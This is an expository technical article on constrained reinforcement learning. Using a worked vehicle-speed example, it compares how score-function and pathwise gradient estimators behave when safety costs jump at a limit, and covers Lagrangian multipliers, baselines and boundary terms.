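# How the choice of gradient estimator shapes what a policy learns under constraints

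## Policies, safety limits and two ways to estimate a gradient

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward; training then makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and a limit on the average cost. A warehouse robot, for instance, should move fast but almost never exceed the speed at which it could injure someone. Most current methods train the agent by gradient steps. They estimate which small change in the agent's parameters would raise the reward, make the same estimate for the cost, and use both estimates to adjust the parameters. Exact gradients are rarely available, so both estimates come from samples.

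Most methods estimate the gradient with one of two families of estimator. The score-function estimator weights each sampled action by how well it turned out, while the pathwise estimator differentiates the outcome. On a smooth reward, they agree on average and differ only in how noisy they are. But safety costs are often not smooth. For example, a cost may be 0 just below a speed limit and 1 just above it. With such a cost, the choice of estimator can affect which behaviour the agent learns and whether that behaviour stays within the limit.

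### The constrained problem

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action *a* from what it observes, *s*. The policies at issue here are random: they assign a probability π(a | s; θ) to each action, and training adjusts the parameters θ, which may be two numbers or the millions of weights in a neural network. The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition between states, and a probability for each next state given the present state and action. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training aims at its average:

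J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A constrained Markov decision process has a cost at each transition as well. In the formulation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the cost has its own discounted sum, and the agent must keep the average of that sum below a limit *d*:

maximise J(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d, where J_C(θ) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The cost is often a violation cost, which is 1 whenever the agent crosses a safety boundary and 0 otherwise. In a single-step task, the average cost is then the probability of a violation. In longer tasks, ignoring the discount, it is the expected number of violations per episode, which does not show how they are spread across episodes. A policy that crosses the boundary once in every episode has the same average cost as one that has no violations in nineteen episodes and twenty in the next. The limit applies to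 the average, so individual violations are still allowed.

Linear programming finds the best policy for small problems with known transition probabilities. Achiam and colleagues studied neural-network policies that control simulated robots, where finding an exact solution is impractical.

### The multiplier and its updates

One obvious approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The trouble is choosing the penalty. If it is too small the agent pays it and speeds; if it is too large the agent barely moves. The Lagrangian method makes the penalty adjustable:

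L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training looks for the θ that maximises L against the λ that minimises it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a growing λ can make L as bad as it likes, so no policy over the limit can be the answer. If the policy stays strictly under the limit, the minimising λ is zero and only the reward counts. In practice the algorithm alternates two small steps:

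θ ← θ + η_θ [∇J(θ) − λ∇J_C(θ)]

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ [J_C(θ) − d])

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and the two η's are step sizes. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a refinement, calls this the canonical first-order scheme for constrained problems. It also describes the scheme as the basis of PPO-Lag, a common method that adds a multiplier to the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. The details vary. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, the multiplier step uses the newly updated policy.

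*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes a well-known defect of this scheme. The multiplier accumulates past error, like the integral term of an industrial controller, so it tends to react late, and the policy overshoots the limit and oscillates around it. To correct this, the paper adds terms for the present error and its rate of change. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the alternating scheme can be slow and sensitive to the ratio of the two step sizes, and reviews newer fixes.

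Those repairs concern the multiplier λ, whereas the choice of gradient estimator affects the update of θ. To update λ, the algorithm needs only the level of the cost, which it can get by averaging the costs it has observed. To update θ, it needs two gradients, ∇J and ∇J_C, which practical algorithms replace with sampled estimates, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes of the same equations. A larger λ scales up the estimate of ∇J_C but does not correct its direction if it is wrong.

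### The score-function estimator

Both gradients have the same form. Take a single step, leave out the state, and let f(a) stand for the outcome of action *a*, be it a reward or a cost. The problem is to find the gradient of the average outcome when θ controls the distribution p(a; θ) of the action. Written as an integral, it is

∇E[f(a)] = ∇ ∫ p(a; θ) f(a) da

Only p depends on θ, so the derivative can move inside and act on p alone:

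= ∫ f(a) ∇p(a; θ) da

This is correct but useless for sampling, since ∇p is not a probability distribution and nobody can draw actions from it. The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies the way out. Because ∇log p = ∇p / p, it follows that ∇p = p ∇log p, and therefore

= ∫ p(a; θ) f(a) ∇log p(a; θ) da

= E[f(a) ∇log p(a; θ)]

The last line is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the agent can estimate it by drawing N actions, multiplying each outcome by the gradient of its action's log-probability, and averaging the products. Statisticians call ∇log p the score, which gives the estimator its name. The score points in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely, so an action with a high outcome moves the parameters strongly in that direction.

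The derivation extends to long episodes with little extra work. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The transition terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero. This leaves the sum of ∇log π(a | s; θ) over the steps, times the return, which the agent can compute without a model of its environment.

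The method's requirements are mild. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, a survey by Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), gives three conditions for moving the derivative inside the integral: p must be continuously differentiable in θ, the product of f and p must be integrable and differentiable in θ, and a single integrable function must bound the size of f∇p for every θ. None of these conditions requires f to be smooth, or even continuous, in the action.

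The score-function estimator can give the wrong gradient when θ determines which actions are possible. Suppose the policy draws *a* uniformly between 0 and θ, and the outcome is *a* itself. The average outcome is θ/2, so the true gradient is ½. The score is −1/θ everywhere in the interval, so the estimator averages to −½, which has the right size but the wrong sign. Mohamed and colleagues use this case to show that the method requires a distribution whose range does not change with θ. A normal distribution meets this requirement because it gives every real number some density.

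### The pathwise estimator

The second derivation starts from how a computer actually produces a random action. To draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it can draw a standard normal number ε and compute a = μ + σε. More generally it draws noise ε from a fixed distribution and computes a = g(ε; θ). The average outcome is the same whichever way one writes it:

∇E[f(a)] = ∇E[f(g(ε; θ))]

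On the right, the expectation runs over ε, whose distribution does not involve θ. The derivative can therefore pass inside directly, and the chain rule does the rest:

= E[∇f(g(ε; θ))]

= E[f′(a) ∇g(ε; θ)]

For each sample, the agent multiplies the slope of the outcome at the sampled action by the rate at which that action changes with θ, holding the noise fixed. The product is the rate at which that sample's outcome would improve or worsen for a small change in θ.

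The pathwise estimator requires more knowledge than the score-function estimator. It needs f′, which must come from a differentiable simulator or a learned approximation of the outcome (a critic). Over a long episode, the chain rule has to run through the dynamics of every step. The action must also be a differentiable function of θ and the noise, so the estimator can't be applied directly to discrete choices such as which word to write next.

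Then there is the condition on f. The literature states it in several ways, and the differences matter here. Mohamed and colleagues give the simple rule that the outcome must be differentiable. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, are more lenient: f(g(ε; θ)) has to be continuous in θ, and it is enough if it has a slope almost everywhere. A cost that is zero up to the speed limit and then rises in proportion to the excess has a kink, and it qualifies. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) asks only for differentiability almost everywhere. Taken literally, that is too weak. A step function has a perfectly good slope everywhere except at the step, yet Schulman and his co-authors name it as a case in which the method fails. Continuity is the part of the condition that cannot go. (The full theorem also needs a bound on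 how steep the outcome gets, which well-behaved costs satisfy.)

### Baselines

The score-function estimator in its raw form has an awkward feature. If every reward is positive, every sampled action pulls the parameters towards itself, good and bad alike, and the right direction emerges only because good actions pull harder. Subtracting a number *b*, the baseline, from the outcome helps:

∇E[f(a)] = E[(f(a) − b) ∇log p(a; θ)]

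Subtracting *b* means the update moves the policy toward actions that turn out better than *b* and away from worse ones. It doesn't change the estimator's average, because the average score is zero. That average is ∫∇p da, which is the gradient of ∫p da, and a probability distribution integrates to 1 for every θ. The baseline may vary with the state or with other samples in the batch, but, as *OrderGrad* (2026) notes in its summary of these methods, it must not depend on the sampled action whose score it multiplies. If it does, this argument no longer holds and the estimator can be biased, meaning that its average differs from the true gradient and more samples won't remove the difference.

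A baseline changes the variance of the estimates, which is their spread around their average. The standard choice is the average outcome, b = E[f(a)], and Schulman and colleagues report that it generally cuts the variance substantially. It is not always the best constant, however, and Mohamed and colleagues caution that the traditional substitute, a running average of past rewards, can fail to lower the variance at all.

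An early set of simulations suggests that a baseline can affect more than the speed of learning. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) describes a single unit that drew numbers from a normal distribution and learned both its mean and its standard deviation. With non-negative rewards and no baseline, the standard deviation could shrink to zero before the mean reached any local maximum, and the unit then stopped exploring. Its updates pointed uphill on average throughout, but a single learning run follows individual noisy updates rather than their average.

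### Names and origins

Both estimators have different names in different fields. Glynn's 1990 article *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* calls the score-function estimator the likelihood-ratio method. Williams called it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The three factors are the step size, the reward minus its baseline, and the score. Many recent papers call the method zeroth-order because it uses the value of the outcome but not its slope. The pathwise estimator is correspondingly called first-order, and is also known as reparameterization, stochastic backpropagation and infinitesimal perturbation analysis.

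According to Mohamed and colleagues, several groups derived the score-function estimator independently in the 1960s, one while designing stable nuclear reactors. Ho and Cao introduced the pathwise estimator in 1983. Much of its early theory comes from the study of queues, where the continuity condition was the central issue. In *Structural Conditions for Perturbation Analysis Derivative Estimation*, Glasserman (1991) observed that the method typically fails when a small change in a parameter swaps the order of two events, such as an arrival and a departure, causing measured performance to jump. He gave checkable conditions under which performance stays continuous even when events change order. A safety boundary presents a similar difficulty.

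The two methods are more closely related than their formulas suggest. *A Unified View of the IPA, SF, and LR Gradient Estimation Techniques* (1990) showed that one can treat the pathwise estimator as a degenerate special case of the other by suitably choosing what counts as the random sample. Williams presented both in one paper, writing a normal draw as μ + σz and differentiating it in a short section on "backpropagating through random number generators". The idea became popular in machine learning only around 2014, through work on generative models by Kingma and Welling and by Rezende and colleagues. A year later Schulman and colleagues gave a general method for programs that mix random and deterministic steps, in which a single gradient can contain terms from both estimators.

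### A vehicle choosing its speed

We can compare the two gradient estimators on a one-step problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent chooses a vehicle's speed a = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ is fixed at 0.1. The agent learns only the mean μ, and its reward is the speed. A speed above 1 is a violation, which is allowed at most 5% of the time.

A violation happens when ε exceeds (1 − μ)/σ. A standard normal number exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%, so the limit requires (1 − μ)/σ to be at least 1.645. Since a higher mean always earns more, the best policy sits exactly on the edge:

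μ = 1 − 1.645σ ≈ 0.836

The multiplier updates also lead towards the best allowed mean. At μ = 0.9 the vehicle breaks the limit 15.9% of the time, and with a step size of 1 the multiplier rises by 0.109. At μ = 0.8 it breaks the limit 2.3% of the time, and the multiplier falls by 0.027, or to zero if it was already below 0.027. The updates balance at the best allowed mean, with λ at about 0.97. Near that mean, raising μ by 0.001 adds about 0.00103 to the probability of a violation, so a penalty of 0.97 per unit of probability cancels the gain in speed.

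The average reward is μ, so the true gradient of the average reward with respect to μ is 1. The pathwise estimator gives this exact value from a single sample. It multiplies the derivative of the action with respect to μ by the derivative of the reward with respect to the action, and both are 1 for any value of ε.

For the score-function estimator, the score of a normal distribution with respect to its mean is (a − μ)/σ², which here equals ε/σ. Each sample therefore contributes

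a · ε/σ = με/σ + ε²

Two equally likely draws show how noisy the estimate is when μ is at its best value. With ε = 1, the speed is 0.936 and the score is 10, so the estimate is 9.36. With ε = −1, the speed is 0.736 and the score is −10, so the estimate is −7.36. The two estimates average exactly 1, but both are far from it and the second has the wrong sign. Over all draws, the estimate is the sum of με/σ, which has mean zero and variance μ²/σ², and ε², which has mean 1 and variance 2. These terms are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of a single estimate is √(μ²/σ² + 2), or about 8.5.

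Setting the baseline b to μ, the average reward, removes the first term. Each sample then contributes ε², which has mean 1 and standard deviation √2, about 1.4. Both draws in the example now give exactly 1. For this problem, μ is the best constant baseline. To reduce the standard error to 0.1, the agent would need about 7,200 samples without the baseline, 200 with it, and one with the pathwise estimator.

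Without a baseline, the gap between the two estimators widens as the policy becomes less random. At σ = 0.01, the best allowed mean is about 0.98 and the standard deviation of the raw score-function estimate is near 98. At σ = 0, the policy has no density to differentiate, so the score-function estimator does not exist, while the pathwise estimator still returns 1. Schulman and colleagues list this among the practical differences between the two.

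A linear reward favours the pathwise estimator because the reward's slope is constant. Somewhat harder tests also favour it, provided the gradients are accurate. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) trained normal distributions to maximise a test function, using the score-function estimator, the pathwise estimator with the true function, and the pathwise estimator with two learned approximations, one accurate and one inaccurate. The score-function runs were noisy and could fail to reach the target. The pathwise updates were stable, but they depended on having the true gradient or a strong approximation to it. The ranking also depends on the function. When Mohamed and colleagues computed variances for a bell-shaped function and made the bell narrower, the variance of the pathwise estimator grew because it relies on slopes, which became steeper over shorter distances, while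 the variance of the score-function estimator could fall.

For the vehicle's reward, both estimators are correct on average, and enough samples or a sensible baseline will remove most of the difference in noise between them. The agent can apply the same two estimators to its violation cost, which is another function of the same action. This cost is 0 at speeds up to 1 and 1 at all higher speeds.

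## When two correct estimators should lead to the same policy

Suppose that both estimators are correct on average, for the cost as well as the reward. There is then a good argument that the choice between them should not affect what the agent learns:

1. Both estimators are unbiased, so they average to the same two gradients, ∇J and ∇J_C.
2. The steps are small enough for the noise in the estimates to average out over many updates.
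3. Both training runs have the same objective, which includes the reward, the cost, the limit and the amount of randomness in the actions.
4. Both runs search the same set of policies.

If all of this holds, the two runs follow nearly the same path and settle at the same kind of stationary point, where no small change in the parameters would improve the policy to first order.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, quote a standard inequality that makes the argument more precise. Let g be the estimated gradient, η the step size, and K a bound on how fast the true gradient changes as the parameters move. After one update,

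E[J(θ_new)] − J(θ) ≥ (η − Kη²/2) ‖E[g]‖² − (Kη²/2) Var(g)

The estimator affects this bound only through its mean and variance, and unbiased estimators share the same mean. For small steps, halving the step size η roughly halves the gain but cuts the loss from noise to a quarter. Mohamed and colleagues treat gradient estimation and optimisation as separate stages. With an unbiased estimate, a standard optimiser is guaranteed to converge, and lower noise allows larger steps. On this view, the estimator affects how long training takes but not the final policy.

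The first premise fails for the pathwise estimator where a cost jumps. It also fails for the score-function estimator if the baseline depends on the sampled action. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that such a baseline can make a policy converge to a worse result. The argument can also fail when both estimators are unbiased.

### Noise can decide where training ends

A problem may have several stationary points, and the argument does not determine which one a run will reach. Even in the vehicle problem, runs can head towards different mean speeds. With λ fixed at 0.97, the penalised objective is the mean speed minus 0.97 times the probability of a violation. It has a local peak at the best allowed mean, 0.836, falls until the mean reaches about 1.164, and then rises without bound. Above 1.164, the vehicle already breaks the speed limit more than 95% of the time, so going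 faster adds very little penalty.

In the earlier example, with the mean at 0.836 and a draw of ε = 1, the score-function estimate is 9.36 without the baseline and 1 with it. The speed is still below 1, so the cost adds nothing. With a step size of 0.05, the mean jumps to 1.30 without the baseline, well past the trough, but moves only to 0.886 with it. From 1.30, the average update raises the speed further, and a multiplier with a step size of 1 grows too slowly to reverse this. Both estimators are unbiased, yet a single update puts the two runs on opposite sides of the trough. Smaller steps make this much less likely. With a step size of 0.001, the same draw would move the mean by less than 0.01, even without the baseline.

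In this example the two estimates differ greatly in variance. Chung and colleagues showed that unbiased estimates with equal variance can also lead to different policies. They used a bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent chooses among a few actions, called arms. The three arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy was a softmax, which gives each arm a probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter, and the starting parameters gave the best arm a probability of only 0.6% and the worst arm 88%. The agent learned by natural policy gradient, a variant of the score-function method that rescales each update to account for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. For a softmax, drawing arm *a* adds

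η (r(a) − b) / π(a)

to that arm's parameter, where b is the baseline. Rarely chosen arms therefore get very large updates.

The variance of these updates is a quadratic function of b with its minimum at b\*, so baselines of b\* − ½ and b\* + ½ give equal variance. Chung and colleagues ran each 15 times with a step size of 0.025. Every run with the higher baseline reached the best arm, but some runs with the lower one settled on the arm with a reward of 0.7. Some runs with b\* itself also settled there, even though b\* gives the least noisy updates. Every run reached the best arm when the baseline was the policy's average reward, which is a more common choice.

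The sign of r(a) − b explains this. If the baseline is low, drawing almost any arm, good or bad, makes the agent more likely to draw it again. If the baseline is high, most draws make the chosen arm less likely, so the agent keeps trying others. For this bandit, the paper proves that the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a worse arm with positive probability, while a noisier baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 works, because drawing any arm then makes the best arm more likely.

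The assumption that noise averages out fails here. Because the update divides by π(a), its variance can grow without limit as an arm's probability approaches zero, and the inequality then gives no useful guarantee for a fixed step size. The policy also determines its own training data, so an unlucky update makes further unlucky updates more likely. In a two-armed version with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the share of 100 runs that ended on the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% and then 22% as the step size increased.

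Chung and Thomas also worked on a follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), which proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's average reward and the step sizes are suitable. Lower variance cannot be the reason, because the variance is unbounded with or without this baseline. The proof uses the chance that the agent draws the same arm forever, which is the product of that arm's probabilities over all updates. If the total probability of the other arms shrinks exponentially, as it can without a baseline, this product stays above zero and the agent may never try anything else. With the baseline, the other arms' total probability shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates, so the product is zero and the agent eventually tries another arm. In one simulation with 20 arms, however,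 a policy that began with 88% of its probability on an arm worth 0.95 took about eight million updates to leave it for one worth 0.97.

Ordinary gradient steps are safer. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that these steps reach the best arm even with a constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant step size, however large, provided no two arms have the same average reward. The ordinary update contains a factor of 1 − π(a), so the policy commits to an arm more slowly as that arm's probability grows. These results support the equivalence argument in the long run, but training runs are finite. Chung and colleagues found that ordinary gradient steps could also leave a policy stuck near a bad arm when the baseline was negative.

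None of these experiments had a safety limit, and all of them used score-function estimators. They show that two unbiased estimators can lead to different policies, but not whether the score-function or the pathwise estimator would do better near a safety boundary. Researchers also have not settled on one view of baselines. In work on language models, *CoRPO* (2025) adopts the view that baselines mainly control how aggressive the updates are, while *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) still derives baselines that minimise variance.

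### Exploration noise is part of the objective

The vehicle's best allowed mean is 1.645σ below the speed limit, a safety margin of 0.16 at σ = 0.1 and 0.03 at σ = 0.02. This margin comes from the randomness of the policy, though it might look like caution learned from a particular estimator. J and J_C are averages over that randomness, so every correct estimator leads to the same margin for a given σ. Comparing one method at σ = 0.1 with another at σ = 0.02 would mostly measure the difference in σ.

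If the agent can also adjust σ, both estimators should reduce it. At the best allowed mean, lowering σ by 0.01 lets the mean speed rise by about 0.016. The ideal policy is then to drive at exactly 1 with no randomness.

Engineers often train a policy with noise and switch the noise off when they deploy it. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, studied this practice without a cost limit. Less noise brings the training objective closer to the one that matters at deployment, but learning can become much slower or get stuck at a poor local optimum. The same group added cost limits in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. With one limit and noise on the actions, they proved that switching off the noise changes the penalised objective by at most

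(1 + λ) M σ √n

where n is the number of action dimensions and M bounds how steeply the expected reward and cost can change as the actions change. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to the noise.

This guarantee does not cover the vehicle's violation cost, which has no finite M. If the mean speed is just above 1, the vehicle breaks the limit about half the time with noise and every time without it. However small σ is, some mean speeds give a gap this large. At the mean it should learn, 0.836, the vehicle never breaks the limit when the noise is switched off, but it drives 0.16 slower than it could.

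The group also trained simulated swimming and hopping robots with a limit on energy use. They trained with noise variances from 0.01 to 1, then switched the noise off. The more noise they had used in training, the more the robots' energy use changed when it was switched off. An intermediate amount gave the best noiseless policy that stayed within the limit.

The choice of estimator can still affect the margin indirectly, through the noise level σ that an engineer chooses. The paper's bound on the variance of the score-function estimate is proportional to 1/σ², so halving σ quadruples the bound. Engineers who use this estimator therefore have a reason to keep σ large, which requires a wide margin. They have less reason to do this with the pathwise estimator when the reward and cost are smooth, so they may choose less noise and end up with a faster vehicle.

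### Some limits call for a random policy

The set of policies being searched can matter more than the estimator. Suppose the vehicle has a top speed of 2. With normal noise at σ = 0.1, the best allowed policy earns an average of 0.836. A deterministic policy, which always picks the same speed, can earn 1. The best policy overall drives at 1 for 95% of the time and at 2 for the other 5%, which uses the whole speeding allowance and earns an average of 1.05. Neither a deterministic policy nor a normal distribution can represent this mixture, however good the gradients are.

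Constrained problems with finitely many states and actions typically require a random policy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) reports Feinberg and Shwartz's result that, with one constraint, a fixed starting state, and the same discount factor for reward and cost, some optimal policy is random in at most one state, where it chooses between two actions. More constraints may require more randomness. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), which builds on Altman's 1999 book, bounds the number of random actions by the number of constraints.

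Ruling out random policies can reduce performance. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) describes a test problem where an agent checks and samples rocks, and deterministic policies did substantially worse on it. According to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), efficient algorithms can compute the best random policy under a limit on expected cost, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The paper gives an efficient method for approximate solutions.

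The optimal policy does not always have to be random. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, proved that an optimal deterministic policy exists, under some general conditions, when no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. The policy can then use the randomness in the state instead of choosing actions at random. If the vehicle had a sensor with a continuous, unpredictable reading, it could drive at 2 whenever the reading fell in its top 5% and at 1 otherwise. This deterministic policy also earns 1.05. Many robots have continuous states, so the need for a random policy may be less common in robotics than the finite theory suggests.

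Where a random policy is necessary, a deterministic one can also keep the multiplier λ from settling. In the example with a top speed of 2, the best deterministic speed is 2 when λ is below 1 and 1 when λ is above 1, so an agent that always picks the best speed for the current λ keeps switching between the two. Each update at speed 2 raises λ 19 times as much as an update at speed 1 lowers it, so the agent spends about one update in twenty at speed 2. Averaged over training, it breaks the speed limit 5% of the time, which the constraint allows. But the policy that the engineer saves at the end either always breaks the speed limit or never does.

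Some pathwise methods learn deterministic policies, which cannot represent a random optimum. This limitation comes from the policies rather than the pathwise estimator, which also works with normal distributions and other continuous random policies. A normal distribution cannot represent the mixture of two speeds, whichever estimator trains it.

The choice of estimator can change the learned policy in four ways. The estimator may give a biased estimate of the cost's gradient, or it may be correct on average but too noisy for the number of samples and the step size. It may also lead the engineer to replace the cost with a smoother one, or to use a different set of policies. In the last two cases, even exact gradients can lead to a different result, because the agent is solving a different problem.

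## What happens where the cost jumps

The vehicle's violation cost is flat on both sides of the speed limit, so a tiny change to one sampled speed almost never changes that sample's cost. The average cost does change with the mean speed, because a higher mean puts more samples over the limit. The pathwise estimator measures only how each sample's own cost responds to a tiny change in its speed, so it misses this effect completely.

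### The boundary term

Let c(a) be the violation cost and φ the density of a standard normal number. A violation occurs when ε exceeds ε\* = (1 − μ)/σ, and the probability of a violation is

J_C(μ) = E[c(a)] = ∫ φ(ε) dε, from ε\* to infinity

The mean μ appears only in the lower end of the integral. Raising μ moves that end down at a rate of 1/σ, and the integral gains a thin slice of height φ(ε\*). The gradient is therefore

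dJ_C/dμ = φ(ε\*)/σ

At the best allowed mean, 0.836, ε\* is 1.645 and φ(ε\*) is 0.103, so the true gradient is about 1.03.

The pathwise estimator reverses the order of operations. It differentiates each sample's cost and then averages, which gives E[c′(a)]. But c′(a) is 0 at every speed except exactly 1, and the chance of drawing exactly 1 is zero. Every sample returns 0, the average is 0, and the variance is 0 too. The exchange of derivative and average, which is harmless for a continuous cost, has dropped a term. For a cost with slopes as well as a jump at 1, the complete rule is

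dJ_C/dμ = E[c′(a)] + Δ · p(1)

where Δ is the height of the jump and p(1) is the density of sampled speeds at the boundary. The product Δ · p(1) is the boundary term. For a parameter other than the mean, it also includes the rate at which that parameter moves a sample sitting on the boundary.

The score-function estimator keeps the boundary term without any special treatment. Its average is

E[c(a) · ε/σ] = (1/σ) ∫ ε φ(ε) dε, from ε\* to infinity

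and since εφ(ε) is the derivative of −φ(ε), this integral is exactly φ(ε\*). The result is again 1.03. About 95% of samples contribute nothing, while each violation contributes 20.6 on average. The method catches the jump because it compares the costs of speeds that lie a finite distance apart, some below the limit and some above.

More samples do not help the pathwise estimator here. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that when a function has a jump, the average of its sampled derivatives almost surely fails to converge to the true gradient of the smoothed function. Estimates that use differences over finite intervals do not have this problem.

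### A growing multiplier with no effect

In the Lagrangian update, the vehicle's mean speed changes in proportion to 1 − λ · dJ_C/dμ. With the correct cost gradient, the two terms cancel at the best allowed mean when λ is about 0.97. The pathwise gradient gives dJ_C/dμ as 0, so the expression equals 1 whatever the value of λ.

Suppose a pathwise run starts at that balance point, with a step size of 0.001 for the mean and 1 for the multiplier. The mean rises by 0.001 at every update:

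| Update | Mean speed | Violations | λ | Correct gradient | Pathwise gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 5% | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 26% | about 10 | about −30 | 1 |
| 165 | 1.00 | 50% | about 30 | about −120 | 1 |
| 265 | 1.10 | 84% | about 94 | about −230 | 1 |

The multiplier grows as it should. By update 165, the correct gradient would push the speed down 120 times as hard as the reward pushes it up, but none of that downward push reaches the policy, so the mean keeps rising for as long as training continues.

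An engineer could notice this from the violation rate or the runaway multiplier, but not from the gradient estimates themselves. A check that measures noise would find no problem with an estimate that has zero variance.

If the agent also learns σ, the pathwise estimate of the violation probability's gradient with respect to σ is again 0, so the agent has no incentive to reduce its randomness. But the true gradient is about 1.70 at this point, which is a strong reason to drive more steadily.

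The result is different when the cost has a slope as well as a jump. Suppose the cost of each violation equals the speed, so the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit and then keeps rising. At a mean of 0.836, the true gradient is about 1.08, of which the boundary term supplies 1.03. The pathwise estimator returns only the remaining 0.05. If the limit on the average cost makes 0.836 the best mean, the policy can still reach it, but the multiplier λ has to grow to about 20 instead of stopping at 0.93. With a single parameter, a larger λ can therefore compensate for a cost gradient that has the right sign but is too small. With many parameters, omitting the boundary term usually changes the gradient's direction as well, which no value of λ can correct.

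Without a multiplier, a biased gradient can also make a run settle in the wrong place. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives a compact example, in which the aim is to maximise the average of

−θ²/2 + (1 if θ + s ≥ 0, otherwise 0)

with s drawn from a standard normal distribution. The pathwise gradient averages −θ, so training stops at θ = 0. The true gradient there is 0.40, and the actual maximum is near θ = 0.37. Nothing in the pathwise run would distinguish this from ordinary convergence.

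### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

The vehicle makes a single decision. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) give the standard statement of the problem for longer tasks in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* They consider an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps and adds normally distributed noise to each action, and prove one lemma for each estimator.

The score-function estimator is unbiased if the policy is continuously differentiable and the costs and dynamics grow no faster than some polynomial. The distribution of starting states must also have finite moments, which rules out extremely heavy tails. Neither the costs nor the dynamics have to be continuous.

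The pathwise estimator needs all of this and two further conditions. The dynamics must be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any point the next state changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state and action. The cost at each step must be continuously differentiable. Under these conditions, the sampled derivatives exist with probability 1 and average to the true gradient. (The formal versions in the appendix add technical requirements, such as a twice-differentiable policy.)

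A 0/1 violation cost meets the growth condition, since it never exceeds 1, but it fails the differentiability condition. The lemma is stricter than necessary here, because it also excludes costs with a kink, which Schulman and colleagues' condition allows.

The condition on the dynamics matters just as much for safety. If a thrown ball passes close to the corner of a wall, a tiny change in the throw can determine whether it clips the corner or clears it, and so greatly change where it lands. The total cost then jumps, even though the cost function varies smoothly with the ball's final position.

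### Steep ramps and empirical bias

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the cost continuous and the pathwise estimator unbiased. Many physics simulators do something similar, for instance by letting friction change over a narrow range of sliding speeds. With a finite number of samples, however, the estimator can still fail in almost the same way as it does with a jump.

Suppose the vehicle's cost rises from 0 to 1 over a range of speeds 0.001 wide, centred on the limit. The slope is 1,000 on this ramp and 0 elsewhere. At the best allowed mean, the chance that a sample lands on the ramp is about 1.03 × 0.001 = 0.00103. The average gradient estimate is therefore 1,000 × 0.00103 = 1.03, which is correct. But about 90% of batches of 100 samples have no sample on the ramp, so they give a gradient of exactly 0, with no spread among the samples. A batch with one sample on the ramp gives 10,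 which is about ten times too large.

Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. In their definition, a random estimate z has (β, Δ, S)-empirical bias if some event has a probability of at least 1 − β and, whenever it occurs,

- the average of z differs from its true mean by at least Δ;
- z stays within a distance S of that conditional average.

When β and S are small and Δ is large, the estimate is usually precise but wrong. For one sample on the vehicle's ramp, the event is that the sample misses the ramp, β is about 0.001, Δ is 1.03 and S is 0. The paper also proves that the variance is at least Δ₀²/β, where Δ₀ is Δ with a small correction that vanishes as β shrinks. For the vehicle, this bound gives a standard deviation of about 32, which is nearly the exact value.

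As the ramp narrows toward zero width, the standard deviation of the pathwise estimate grows without limit. It is about 320 at a width of 0.00001. At a width of zero, the ramp is a jump again, the standard deviation drops to 0, and the estimate becomes biased in the strict sense. The score-function estimator hardly changes at any of these widths. It relies on violations, which make up one sample in twenty, so fewer than 1% of batches of 100 have none.

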